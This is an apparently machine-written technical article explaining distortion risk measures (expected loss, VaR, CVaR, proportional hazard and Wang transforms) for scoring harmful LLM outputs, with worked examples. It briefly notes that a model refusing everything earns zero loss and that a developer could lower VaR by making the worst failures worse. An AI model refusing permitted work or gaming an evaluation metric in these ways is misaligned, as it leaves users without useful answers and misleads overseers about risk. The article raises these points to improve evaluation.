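# Distortion risk measures in AI safety evaluation: weighting the quantiles of loss

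## Losses, quantiles and averages

A distortion risk measure condenses a distribution of losses into one number. It averages the quantiles of the losses (the values that mark off the lowest tenth, the lowest half, the lowest nine tenths and so on) with weights that the user chooses. The mathematics comes from insurance, finance and statistics. Machine learning researchers now apply these measures, which some papers call "quantile-based risk measures", to the outputs of predictive systems and large language models. Most of a typical chatbot's replies are harmless, and a plain average weights the few harmful ones only in proportion to their number. A distortion risk measure can give them more weight, which makes it attractive for safety evaluation.

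The main questions are which summary of the losses should guide a decision about a model's outputs and whether an evaluator can estimate that summary from the available scores.

### From an output to a loss

A loss is a number that scores how bad one output is, and higher is worse. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023), a framework for choosing the instructions given to a language model, distinguishes loss from risk, which summarises losses across the whole population of outputs. The mean is one such risk, and the most familiar. Losses in the paper usually lie between 0 and 1, and either a person or an automatic model can assign them. The judge does not always need a correct answer for comparison, since a toxicity classifier can score the reply alone. If a higher score means a better output, the evaluator reverses the scale. For example, ROUGE, which measures the overlap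 between a summary and a reference text, becomes a loss as one minus ROUGE.

A judge that grades only success or failure can miss harm that a finer scale would record. Tests of AI agents (models that act through software tools) often record only whether an attack succeeded. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, instead grades the agent's action on seven levels, according to whether it was reversible, whether it reached another party and whether it expanded the agent's privileges. This grading uncovered, among other cases, a defence with an attack-success rate of zero that still let information leak to another party through an unfiltered tool.

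Even on a fine scale, what a score means depends on context. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace and acceptable in historical scholarship. They also assign zero loss to every refusal, so a model that never answers always has zero loss. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, describe the same problem in medical imaging, where software that marks every pixel of a scan as tumour misses no tumour but is useless to the doctor. A low loss, however one summarises it, is not evidence that the outputs are useful.

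### Three sources of randomness

An evaluator who scores the same model twice will rarely get the same list of losses. Chen and colleagues define the distribution of loss jointly over three random variables: the prompt, the model's response to it, and the judge's rating of that response.

For prompts and responses, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard identity, the law of total variance:

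total variance = variance of the average score from prompt to prompt + average variance between answers to one prompt

The first term matters only when the goal is to learn how the model will behave on prompts outside a fixed list. Generating more answers to the prompts on that list will not shrink it.

The second source can be large in safety testing. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label. One request for copyrighted text received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. Some of this variation comes from the judge, not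 the models, and the models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for larger systems.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same pairs of answers fifty times. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict, so an automatic judge can give different verdicts on the same text. The study covered only 29 pairs, which Yagubyan chose because they were close in quality, and it recorded choices between answers rather than losses.

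Which source matters most depends on the test. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) split the variance of scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions whose answers are marked from 1 to 10. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated a variance of 0.39 between questions, essentially zero between repeated answers, and 0.43 from differences in the judges' strictness. For the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 1.53, 0.27 and 0.95. The residual, which includes the judges' own noise, was large for both models.

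*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that, for three recent models, sampling new responses produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as re-running the judges. This seems to point the other way from Zhu and colleagues' result, but the benchmark measures how much a fixed group of judges' scores change on a second run, whereas Zhu and colleagues measure how far one judge's scores are from another's. A group's scores can change very little between runs and still be too lenient.

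### The distribution and its quantiles

Write X for the loss of an output drawn at random, with all three sources at work. The cumulative distribution function gives the share of outputs whose loss is at most x:

F(x) = P(X ≤ x)

The quantile function runs in the opposite direction. It starts from a share p and returns a loss:

F⁻¹(p) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ p

F⁻¹(p) is the smallest loss x such that at least a share p of the outputs have a loss of x or less. The words "at least" are needed because real outputs often have the same score. If three outputs in ten have a loss of zero, F jumps from 0 to 0.3 at zero, and no loss corresponds to a share of exactly 0.2. F⁻¹(0.2) is still defined, and equals zero.

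A small sample will serve for all the worked examples. Ten outputs received these losses, here in increasing order:

0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9

For the moment, treat the ten as the entire distribution, each with probability one tenth. How well ten scores represent the outputs nobody scored is a problem of estimation, and a separate one. The quantile function of the sample is a staircase:

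| Share p | Quantile F⁻¹(p) | Width of step × height |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| above 0.7, up to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| above 0.8, up to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| above 0.9, up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

### Expected loss as an area

The last column adds up to 0.25. So does the ordinary calculation, in which the ten losses sum to 2.5 and division by ten gives 0.25. The agreement is no accident of the sample, because for any distribution with a finite mean

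expected loss = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dp

If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the quantile F⁻¹(U) is at most x exactly when U is at most F(x), which happens with probability F(x). F⁻¹(U) therefore has the same distribution as the loss, and so the same mean. This means that the mean loss is the average height of the quantile curve between 0 and 1, which is the area under the curve when losses are never negative.

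Expected loss is a weighted average of the quantiles of loss in which every quantile has the same weight, so the best tenth of the outputs counts as much as the worst tenth. Distortion risk measures use a distortion function to change these weights.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Two other summaries come from the same curve. Value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the height of the curve at β, F⁻¹(β). In the sample, 0.4 is the smallest number such that eight outputs in ten have a loss at or below it, so VaR at level 0.8 is 0.4.

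Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β, also called expected shortfall, is the average height of the curve to the right of that point:

CVaR at level β = (1 / (1 − β)) × ∫ F⁻¹(p) dp, with p running from β to 1

At level 0.8, the two right-hand steps of the staircase contribute 0.06 and 0.09. Dividing their sum by 0.2, the width of the tail, gives 0.75, which is the plain average of the two worst losses.

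The CVaR integral always covers exactly the worst share 1 − β of outputs, counting part of an output if necessary. At level 0.75, the worst quarter of the ten outputs in the sample is two and a half outputs, so CVaR is (0.9 + 0.6 + half of 0.4) / 2.5 = 0.68. With discrete scores like these, CVaR can differ from the average of all losses at or above VaR, which here would count the 0.4 in full and give about 0.63.

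Papers also differ in which end of the scale is bad. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) scores each run of an agent by its reward, where higher is better, and writes CVaR@α for the mean reward over the worst fraction α of runs, with α = 0.2 by default. If losses are used instead of rewards, the same tail has level β = 0.8.

### What each number leaves out

The mean of 0.25 is the right figure for estimating a total. If a thousand outputs follow this distribution, their losses will add up to about 250. But the mean doesn't show how the harm is spread, since ten outputs with a loss of 0.25 each would have the same mean. Chen and colleagues object to using the mean for tail events because, they argue, most generated text is normal and the mean largely reflects that text.

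A VaR of 0.4 means that at least eight outputs in ten have a loss of 0.4 or less. Requirements often take this form. Zollo and colleagues imagine an organisation that wants at least 92.5 per cent of its chatbot's replies to have a toxicity score below 0.05. Such a rule is easy to explain and check, but the organisation could meet it whether the remaining 7.5 per cent of replies were mildly rude or appalling. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) describes VaR as the maximum loss after excluding the highest 1 − β share of losses as outliers. Excluding them is sensible when the extreme scores are probably mistakes, but in a safety evaluation they may belong to the very outputs the evaluator is looking for.

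VaR can also depend heavily on the level the evaluator chooses. In the sample, it is 0.4 at level 0.8 and 0.6 just above that level. When the right level is uncertain, Snell and colleagues suggest averaging the quantiles over a range of levels.

CVaR reflects the size of the losses beyond VaR. Here it is 0.75, which means that the model's worst fifth of outputs are bad on average. Losses below the cut-off don't affect CVaR, and because it is an average, worst losses of 0.5 and 1.0 would give the same 0.75 as 0.6 and 0.9.

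| Ten losses | Expected loss | VaR at 0.8 | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Two highest raised to 1 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Eight lowest raised to 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| All ten equal to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a yes-or-no loss, most of these differences disappear. If a share q of outputs fails with loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, expected loss is q. VaR at level β is 0 when q is no more than 1 − β, and 1 otherwise. CVaR is q divided by 1 − β, up to a ceiling of 1, so a failure rate of 3 per cent gives a CVaR of 0.15 at level 0.8. Below the ceiling, CVaR ranks models as the failure rate does. A tail measure needs graded losses to add anything to the failure rate, which is a practical argument for severity scales like Owiredu-Ashley's. That scale ranks its seven levels but doesn't specify how much worse each is than the one below, so the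 evaluator has to decide whether the top level is six times as bad as the first or a hundred times. Expected loss and CVaR depend on that decision, but VaR falls at the same severity level whatever numbers the evaluator assigns, provided they preserve the order.

The evaluator must also decide what counts as one loss. Suppose the ten losses came from five prompts with two responses each, paired as 0.9 with 0, 0.6 with 0, 0.4 with 0, and twice 0.2 with 0.1. Averaging within each prompt first, as many benchmarks do to reduce noise, gives scores of 0.45, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. The mean is still 0.25, but the CVaR at level 0.8 falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Both CVaR figures are correct. The lower one is the average loss over the worst fifth of prompts, and the higher one is the average over the worst fifth of responses, which better describes the risk to a user who receives a single response.

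A second model might have a loss of 0.3 on every output. The first model has a lower expected loss, 0.25 against 0.30, but a much higher CVaR at level 0.8, 0.75 against 0.30. The definitions of these measures don't determine which model the evaluator should release, and the first model's CVaR is based on only two of its ten scores.

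## How a distortion function sets the weights

Expected loss, VaR and CVaR are three of many distortion risk measures. An evaluator picks one by choosing a distortion function g, which maps probabilities to probabilities and never decreases, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1.

### Distorting the probability of exceeding a loss

The share of outputs with a loss above x is 1 − F(x). When losses are never negative, the area under this curve is the expected loss:

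expected loss = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(x)) dx

A distortion risk measure applies g to the exceedance probability before taking the area:

ρ_g(X) = ∫₀^∞ g(1 − F(x)) dx

If g(u) = u, the result is the mean. If g(u) is larger than u, every exceedance probability between 0 and 1 rises, and the measure is at least as large as the mean. The square root, g(u) = √u, has this effect, and it raises small probabilities by a larger factor. It turns 0.81 into 0.9 but 0.01 into 0.1. In the ten-loss sample, seven outputs have a loss above 0, five have a loss above 0.1, and so on:

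| Range of x | Share exceeding x | Width × share | Root of share | Width × root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.837 | 0.0837 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.707 | 0.0707 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.548 | 0.1095 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.447 | 0.0894 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.316 | 0.0949 |
| Total | | 0.25 | | 0.448 |

The result, 0.448, lies between the mean of 0.25 and the CVaR of 0.75 at level 0.8.

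Applying g to the probability of exceeding a loss, rather than to the probability of each score, keeps trivial scoring differences from changing the result much. If an evaluator instead took the square root of each score's own probability, the two outputs tied at 0.2 would have a combined weight of √0.2, or 0.447. If the judge had scored one of them 0.201, each would have a weight of √0.1, and their combined weight would be 0.632. With exceedance probabilities, the same change moves the result by less than 0.0001.

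For losses that can be negative, the general formula in *Distortion Riskmetrics on General Spaces* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2020) subtracts a second integral, of 1 − g(1 − F(x)) over negative x. This second integral is unnecessary when losses lie between 0 and 1.

On a pass-or-fail test, the measure is g applied to the failure rate. If a share q of outputs fails with loss 1 and the rest have loss 0, then 1 − F(x) equals q for every x from 0 up to 1, and the area is g(q). Wang and colleagues use this case to prove that two different distortion functions can't define the same measure. An evaluator can also use it to judge a proposed g from what it does to familiar failure rates. With g(u) = √u, a failure rate of 1 per cent gives a risk of 0.1, and one failure in a million gives 0.001.

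### From exceedance probabilities to quantiles

The same measure is a weighted average of quantiles. The derivation is simplest when g is absolutely continuous, which means that integrating its derivative g′ recovers g. The square root is absolutely continuous even though its slope is infinite at zero. So is the distortion function for CVaR, which has a corner but no jump.

1. Because g(0) = 0, the distorted probability g(1 − F(x)) is the integral of g′(u) as u runs from 0 to 1 − F(x).
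2. Substitute u = 1 − p and write w(p) for g′(1 − p). The distorted probability is now the integral of w(p) as p runs from F(x) to 1. In other words, it is the total weight on the levels above F(x).
3. Integrating over x gives a double integral of w(p) over all pairs (x, p) with x ≥ 0 and p > F(x). Since w is never negative, the order of integration doesn't affect the result.
4. Hold p fixed. F⁻¹(p) is the smallest loss at which F reaches p, so F(x) is below p exactly when x is below F⁻¹(p). The values of x that qualify therefore run from 0 to F⁻¹(p), an interval of length F⁻¹(p).
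5. Integrating over x first gives w(p) × F⁻¹(p), and what remains is an integral over p:

ρ_g(X) = ∫₀¹ w(p) F⁻¹(p) dp

The weights integrate to g(1) − g(0) = 1, so the measure is a weighted average of the quantiles of loss. The actuarial scientist Shaun Wang (1996), in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, explains the equivalence with a picture. The area under the exceedance curve is the same whether you cut it into vertical strips, one for each loss, or horizontal strips, one for each probability.

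For ten equally likely losses in increasing order, the weight on the i-th is the difference between g at (11 − i)/10 and g at (10 − i)/10. For √u, the best output has a weight of 1 − √0.9 and the worst has a weight of √0.1:

| Rank | Loss | Weight under √u | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.051 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.0062 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.0067 |
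| 6 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.0149 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.085 | 0.0169 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.101 | 0.0402 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.131 | 0.0786 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.2846 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.448 |

Expected loss would give each row a weight of 0.1. Under √u, the worst output has about six times the weight of the best and contributes almost two thirds of the measure's value. But the eight lowest losses, which get no weight under CVaR at level 0.8, still have 55 per cent of the weight. If they all rose to 0.4, the √u measure would rise from 0.448 to 0.584. If the two highest losses rose to 1 instead, it would rise to 0.532. This makes √u a reasonable choice for an evaluator who is most worried about the worst outputs but also wants the measure to reflect a general decline in quality.

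### When g jumps

If g jumps by c at u, the quantile at level 1 − u has a weight of c by itself, which no ordinary function w can represent. VaR is the extreme case, because its distortion function jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 1 − β, so all the weight is on the quantile at level β.

With tied scores, the value of g exactly at the jump can matter. In the sample, F stays at 0.8 between 0.4 and 0.6, so the 0.8 quantile can be defined in two ways. The lower quantile is 0.4, the smallest loss at which F reaches 0.8, and the upper quantile is 0.6, where F first exceeds 0.8. As Wang and colleagues explain, left-continuous distortion functions correspond to lower quantiles and right-continuous ones to upper quantiles, so the measure is 0.4 if g(0.2) = 0 and 0.6 if g(0.2) = 1. If g(0.2) is one half, g is continuous from neither side, and the measure is the average of the two quantiles, 0.5.

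These differences vanish when the quantile function has no jumps, but jumps are common with model outputs because judges often use a few fixed scores. The integral of g(1 − F(x)) over x gives the right answer in every case, so it makes sense to use it as the definition and derive the quantile formula from it.

A jump at u = 0 puts weight on the worst loss in the distribution, however rare it is. *Portfolio Optimization with Spectral Measures of Risk* allows for this by adding a separate worst-case term to the weights. For example, if g(u) = 0.1 + 0.9u for every u above zero, the measure is one tenth of the worst loss plus nine tenths of the mean, or 0.315 for the sample. To use such a measure on a real model, the evaluator would need to know the worst loss the model can produce.

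### The main choices

The weight curve for expected loss is a horizontal line at height 1. The curve for VaR is a spike at β and zero everywhere else.

CVaR at level β has the distortion function g(u) = min(u/(1 − β), 1), which rises linearly to 1 at u = 1 − β and stays there. Its weight curve is zero up to β and constant after it. *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function* (2011) gives this constant as 1/(1 − β), where 1 − β is the size of the tail. The weight is therefore 5 at β = 0.8 and 100 at β = 0.99.

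Snell and colleagues average over a band of quantiles, a measure that Wang and colleagues list as Range Value-at-Risk. Its weight curve is a rectangle that ends before level 1. For a band from level 0.7 to level 0.9, the rectangle's height is again 5, and the measure of the sample is 0.5, the average of 0.4 and 0.6. The loss of 0.9 lies above the band and has no weight, so a catastrophic output there would not affect the measure.

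The **proportional hazard transform** is g(u) = u^a, with a between 0 and 1. Its name comes from survival analysis, where the hazard rate at x is the rate at which the exceedance probability falls at x, divided by that probability. Raising the exceedance probability to the power a multiplies the hazard rate by a at every x, so the distorted probability falls more slowly and the tail becomes heavier. The square root is the case a = 1/2, with weight curve 1/(2√(1 − p)). The weight starts at one half, crosses 1 at p = 0.75, reaches 5 at p = 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

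Shaun Wang preferred this transform to the others he examined because its slope at zero is infinite. When g is concave (it bends downwards, like the square root), the ratio g(u)/u grows or stays the same as u shrinks, but never exceeds the slope at zero. For CVaR at level 0.8 that slope is 5, so a harm's weight is at most five times its probability, however rare the harm is. The slope of √u at zero is infinite, and a harm with a probability of one in a million gets a thousand times that probability as its weight.

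Wang tested the effect of an infinite slope on two risks, each with an expected loss of 1. One was a loss of 4 with probability one quarter, and the other had a Pareto distribution with a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite. He set the parameter of each transform so that the first risk had a premium of 1.3. The proportional hazard transform then gave the Pareto risk a premium of about 1.61, while the six alternatives with a finite slope gave it between 1.25 and 1.29, less than the risk with a maximum loss of 4. An infinite slope doesn't guarantee the higher premium, and Wang gives a counterexample. Most language model evaluations limit losses to the range from 0 to 1, where the variance can't be infinite, so his test doesn't carry over to them directly. The concern about rare and extreme harms still applies, but a steep g makes the result depend on outputs so rare that a test may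 contain none of them.

The test used a power of about 0.81, which distorts much less than the square root. That power gives 0.31 instead of 0.448 on the ten-loss sample. The "square-root functions" in Wang's paper are a different family, with a finite slope at zero.

Another entry in his list, the dual-power transform, has the distortion function g(u) = 1 − (1 − u)^k. When k is a whole number, the measure is the expected value of the worst loss among k independent outputs, because all k losses are at most x with probability F(x)^k. For k = 2, the weight curve is the straight line 2p, and the measure of the sample is 0.397. This interpretation suits language models because an evaluator who expects a user to request several answers can choose k to match, and so has a concrete reason for the weights that an arbitrary power of u does not provide.

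The **Wang transform** is g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + θ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability to a position on the normal curve, moves the position by θ and converts it back. Shaun Wang introduced it in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, and showed that it keeps a normal loss normal with the same standard deviation σ, but moves the mean from μ to μ + θσ, which is the value of the risk measure. For θ = 1, the weight curve starts near zero, passes 1 at about p = 0.69 and reaches 6.2 at p = 0.99. The transform puts far less weight than √u on the best outputs. It puts more weight than √u at p = 0.99, where √u gives 5, but less at p = 0.999, where the weights are 13.3 for the Wang transform and 15.8 for √u.

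| Measure | g(u) | Weight w(p) | The sample | 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | u | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| VaR at 0.8 | 0 up to 0.2, then 1 | spike at 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | min(5u, 1) | 5 above 0.8, else 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Band from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 up to 0.1, 1 from 0.3, straight between | 5 inside the band, else 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Proportional hazard, a = 1/2 | √u | 1/(2√(1 − p)) | 0.448 | 0.10 |
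| Dual power, k = 2 | 1 − (1 − u)² | 2p | 0.397 | 0.020 |
| Wang transform, θ = 1 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 1) | exp(Φ⁻¹(p) − 1/2) | 0.544 | 0.092 |

The measures rank differently in the last two columns. CVaR at 0.8 gives the highest value for the sample, but √u and the Wang transform give higher values than it does when 1 per cent of outputs fail. One set of losses is therefore not enough to rank distortion functions from mild to severe. One measure is at least as large as another for every distribution only if its g is at least as large at every u.

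An evaluator can also mix distortion functions. If g is the average of two functions, the measure is the average of their two measures. Half expected loss and half CVaR at 0.8 gives 0.50 for the sample, with a weight curve of 0.5 up to level 0.8 and 3 above it. The square root is also a mixture, half expected loss and half an average of CVaRs at every level, which comes to about 0.65 for the sample. Mixtures may be easier to defend to people outside statistics, since each part has a plain meaning.

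### From choice theory to insurance and finance

Economists had the idea first. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a person weights the utility of each payment by its probability. John Quiggin (1982) allowed the person to distort the probabilities as well, after ranking the outcomes. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice (1987) kept the distorted probabilities but left the payments as they were. *Dynamic Portfolio Allocation, the Dual Theory of Choice and Probability Distortion Functions* (Hamada, Sherris and van der Hoek, 2006) explains that expected utility is linear in probabilities and distorts payments, while the dual theory does the reverse.

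Yaari derived the formula from axioms about preferences. According to the Experimental Economics Center's (2006) summary of his theorem, a person's preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when the person compares prospects by the integral of f(G(t)) for some continuous, non-decreasing function f, where G(t) is the probability of a payment above t. This is the integral of g(1 − F(x)) with gains in place of losses. Hamada and colleagues call this integral a "corrected mean", in which the payment t has the weight g′(G(t)). Whether a rational person should choose this way is a separate question from whether the formula is a useful summary of losses.

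Shaun Wang came to the same formula from a problem in insurance. Insurers often divide a risk into layers. One contract might cover the part of a loss between 1 and 2 million, and another the part between 2 and 3 million. The expected cost of a layer is the area under the exceedance curve between its two limits. Wang wanted premiums that were above expected cost and that added up across the layers to the premium for the whole risk. Raising the curve from 1 − F(x) to g(1 − F(x)) increases the area under it, and the areas of the layers still add up to the total area.

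His other requirements fix the shape of g. A risk with no possible loss should cost nothing to insure, so g(0) = 0, and a certain loss of 1 should cost 1, so g(1) = 1. A loss is less likely to reach the higher of two layers of equal width, so that layer should never cost more, which means g can't decrease. The ratio of premium to expected loss should also rise with the layer, which requires g to be concave.

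The layers also apply to model outputs if severity replaces money. The band of losses from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.03 to the sample's expected loss and about 0.095 to its √u measure, roughly three times as much. The band from 0 to 0.1 adds only 1.2 times as much to the √u measure as to the expected loss.

In 2000, Wang replaced the power function with what is now called the Wang transform. According to Hamada and colleagues, the earlier transform could not price assets and liabilities together. The reason is that turning losses into gains by changing their sign replaces g(u) with 1 − g(1 − u). This turns a power of u into a function from a different family, whereas the Wang transform keeps its form and only θ changes, to −θ. Wang set θ using the capital asset pricing model, in which the reward for a risk depends on how closely it follows the whole market. Model outputs have no such market, so an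 evaluator who uses the transform needs another basis for θ.

Researchers in finance arrived by a third route, starting from expected shortfall, which had recently been shown to be coherent (it satisfies four axioms for a sensible measure of risk). In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (2001), Acerbi asked whether other weighted averages of the tail were coherent too, and produced new coherent measures by mixing expected shortfalls at different levels. The 2002 journal version made these "spectral risk measures" widely known. Their weights must be non-negative, integrate to 1 and never fall as outcomes get worse. Acerbi sums up the last condition as "bigger weights to worse cases". VaR fails that condition because it gives no weight to losses beyond the spike.

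Acerbi learned from a colleague, Dirk Tasche, that one of Wang's theorems in the insurance literature was strikingly similar to his own main result. *Kernel Based Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (2019) cites a 2008 proof that the spectral and distortion descriptions are equivalent. The equivalence holds only for coherent measures, since VaR and the average over a band are distortion risk measures but not spectral ones.

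None of these traditions identifies a single correct g. Acerbi says that financial arguments supply no natural choice within his class and that the decision is subjective. A subjective choice is fine for an investor managing their own money. But an organisation that evaluates a model for the public needs to give reasons for its weights, and should choose them before it sees the results.

### Reading the notation

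Wang and colleagues list several names for the same mathematics: L-functionals in statistics, dual utilities in decision theory, distorted premium principles in insurance and distortion risk measures in finance. *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* (2013) uses the term "weighted Value-at-Risk" and writes the weights as σ.

Some papers measure profits and others measure losses, which causes more confusion than the differences in names. Acerbi uses profits, so the low quantiles are the bad ones and his weight function φ decreases. In the notation used here, φ is g′, the derivative of the distortion function, and w(p) = φ(1 − p). *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* uses losses, so its weight function σ increases. Likewise, a cautious decision-maker has a convex distortion function in Hamada and colleagues' paper, which uses gains, and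 a concave one in Wang's, which uses losses.

Papers can also define the level differently. Acerbi's α is the size of the tail, so his α of 0.05 corresponds to β = 0.95. He uses "CVaR" for the average of all losses at or beyond VaR, and he calls the CVaR used here "expected shortfall".

Some papers use ψ for the weight density w(p), and others use it for the cumulative weight 1 − g(1 − p), which is the total weight on all levels up to p. In a formula that integrates F⁻¹(p) dψ(p), ψ is the cumulative weight; in one that integrates F⁻¹(p) ψ(p) dp, it is the density. For expected loss, the density is 1 at every level and the cumulative weight is p. For CVaR, the density jumps from 0 to 1/(1 − β) at level β, and the cumulative weight rises from 0 at β to 1 at p = 1.

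Confusing a distortion function with its density can produce a plausible but wrong number. If someone takes the distortion function ψ(p) = p from one paper and uses it as the density in another paper's formula, the "expected loss" of the ten-loss sample comes out at 0.199 instead of 0.25. A simple check is to give every output a loss of 1, because a correctly weighted average must then equal 1, while the faulty formula gives 0.5.

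## Which weightings reward caution

A developer can lower some distortion risk measures by making the worst outputs worse, if a few milder ones improve slightly. The shape of the distortion function g determines whether this is possible. Mathematicians in finance found the condition on g while studying how the risks of separate investments combine.

### What all distortion risk measures share

Four properties follow directly from the quantile formula:

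- Monotonicity: if some losses rise and none fall, the measure can't fall.
- Translation: adding 0.1 to every loss adds 0.1 to the measure.
- Scaling: doubling every loss doubles the measure.
- Comonotonic additivity: if two losses rise and fall together, the measure of their sum is the sum of their measures.

Because of the translation and scaling properties, an evaluator can convert ratings from 1 to 10 linearly into losses from 0 to 1 without changing how the measure ranks models, but a nonlinear conversion can change the ranking.

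Two losses are comonotonic if no output is worse than another on one loss and better on the other. Suppose the two worst outputs in the ten-loss sample also leak private data, and the evaluator scores each leak as a further loss of 0.3. Under g(u) = √u, the measure of the leak loss alone is 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.134. The leak loss and the original loss are comonotonic, so each quantile of their sum is the sum of their quantiles, and the measure of the combined loss is 0.448 + 0.134 = 0.582.

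Wang and colleagues also prove the converse, that if losses are bounded, any measure that depends only on their distribution and satisfies monotonicity, translation and comonotonic additivity is a distortion risk measure. The mean plus one standard deviation, a common alternative, is not one because it violates monotonicity. A model that fails with loss 1 on 90 per cent of its outputs would score 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, which is worse than the score of 1 for a model that always fails.

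### Harms that fall on different outputs

Losses often don't rise and fall together. A toxic reply may leak nothing, and a polite one may disclose a home address. A measure ρ is subadditive if, for any two losses X and Y,

ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) calls a risk measure coherent if it has four properties: subadditivity, monotonicity, translation and scaling. Every distortion risk measure has the last three, so it is coherent if and only if it is subadditive.

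VaR is not subadditive. Suppose that of ten outputs, two are toxic, two others leak private data, and six are harmless. Each toxic or leaking output has a loss of 0.5.

| Measure | Toxicity | Privacy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| VaR at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √u | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.316 |

Eight outputs in ten have no toxicity and eight in ten leak nothing, so both VaRs are zero. But only six in ten are free of both harms. If one team tests for toxicity and another for privacy, each can report a VaR of zero for a model whose combined VaR is 0.5. With a subadditive measure, the sum of the two teams' results is always an upper limit on the combined risk, though possibly a loose one.

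VaR is subadditive in some special cases. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, mention elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution, at levels of 0.5 and above. Harm scores have many zeros and a few high values, so their distribution is very different from a normal one.

### Why g must be concave

A distortion risk measure is subadditive exactly when g is concave. One direction needs only two yes-or-no harms. Suppose each harm has a loss of 1 and affects a share (a + b)/2 of outputs. Both harms occur together in a share a, so at least one occurs in a share b. The measure of each harm alone is g((a + b)/2). The sum of the losses exceeds 0 with probability b and exceeds 1 with probability a, so its measure is g(a) + g(b). Subadditivity therefore requires

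g(a) + g(b) ≤ 2 × g((a + b)/2)

for every a and b with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1. At the midpoint between any two points, g must be at least as high as the straight line that joins them, and for a non-decreasing function this is the same as being concave. The toxicity and privacy example has a = 0 and b = 0.4. For VaR at level 0.8, the left side is 0 + 1 and the right side is 0.

For the other direction, *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts and Wang, 2015) includes an argument that works on a list of scores. With n equally likely outputs, CVaR at level 1 − m/n is the average of the m largest losses, which is the highest average over any m outputs. The CVaR of X + Y uses the same m outputs for both losses. The separate CVaRs of X and Y can each use a different set, so their sum is at least as high. CVaR is therefore subadditive, as is any mixture of CVaRs, and every concave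 g gives such a mixture.

A distortion function g is concave when its slope never increases with u. Because w(p) is the slope at u = 1 − p, this means the weight never falls as the loss gets worse. Expected loss, CVaR, the proportional hazard and dual-power transforms, and the Wang transform with θ of zero or more all meet this condition. The band from 0.7 to 0.9 does not, because its weight drops to zero above level 0.9. If two harms each affect a different tenth of outputs, this band gives each harm a measure of zero but gives their sum a positive measure.

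If g is not concave, an evaluator can replace it with the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. Wang and colleagues show that, among convex measures that depend only on the distribution and satisfy a continuity condition, the resulting measure is the smallest that is never below the original. For VaR at level β, the replacement is CVaR at the same level. For the band from 0.7 to 0.9, it is CVaR at 0.7, which raises the measure of the ten-loss sample from 0.50 to 0.63.

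### Moving harm into the tail

Concavity also matters to an evaluator who never adds two kinds of harm. Lowering the eighth loss in the ten-loss sample from 0.4 to 0.3 and raising the tenth from 0.9 to 1 keeps the mean at 0.25 but puts more of the harm in the worst output. CVaR at 0.8 rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and the √u measure rises from 0.448 to 0.470, but VaR at 0.8 falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A developer who used VaR to choose between the two versions would pick the one with the more extreme failure.

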